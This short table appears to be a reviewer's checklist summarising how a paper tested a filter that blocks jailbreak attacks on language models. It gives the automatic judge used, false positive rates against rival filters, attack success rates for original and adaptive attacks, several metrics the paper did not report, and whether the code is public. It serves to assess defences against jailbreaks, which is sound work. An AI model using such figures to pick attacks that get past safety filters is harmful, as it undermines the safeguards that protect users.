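| How the testers judged replies, and how many successes people confirmed | StrongREJECT, an automatic judge; no human confirmation reported |
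| Requests broken by at least one attack, total requests, and queries allowed for each | Not reported; the paper counts prompts |
| Requests broken with the filter off | Not reported |
| Harmless prompts: source, number tested, number blocked, and number blocked per million | Written by ChatGPT; 1,000; 16; 16,000 |
| False positive rate of each filter in the comparison | 1.6%, against 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.2% for rivals |
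| Plausible range for the true false positive rate | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| Success of the original attacks and of the adaptive attack | 4.9% and 1.4% of prompts (failed check) |
| Change in success after doubling the search | Not reported |
| Success with and without access to the memory | Not reported |
| Success of the same attack on a deliberately weak filter | Not reported |
| Whether the code, memory and attack results are public | The code is public |
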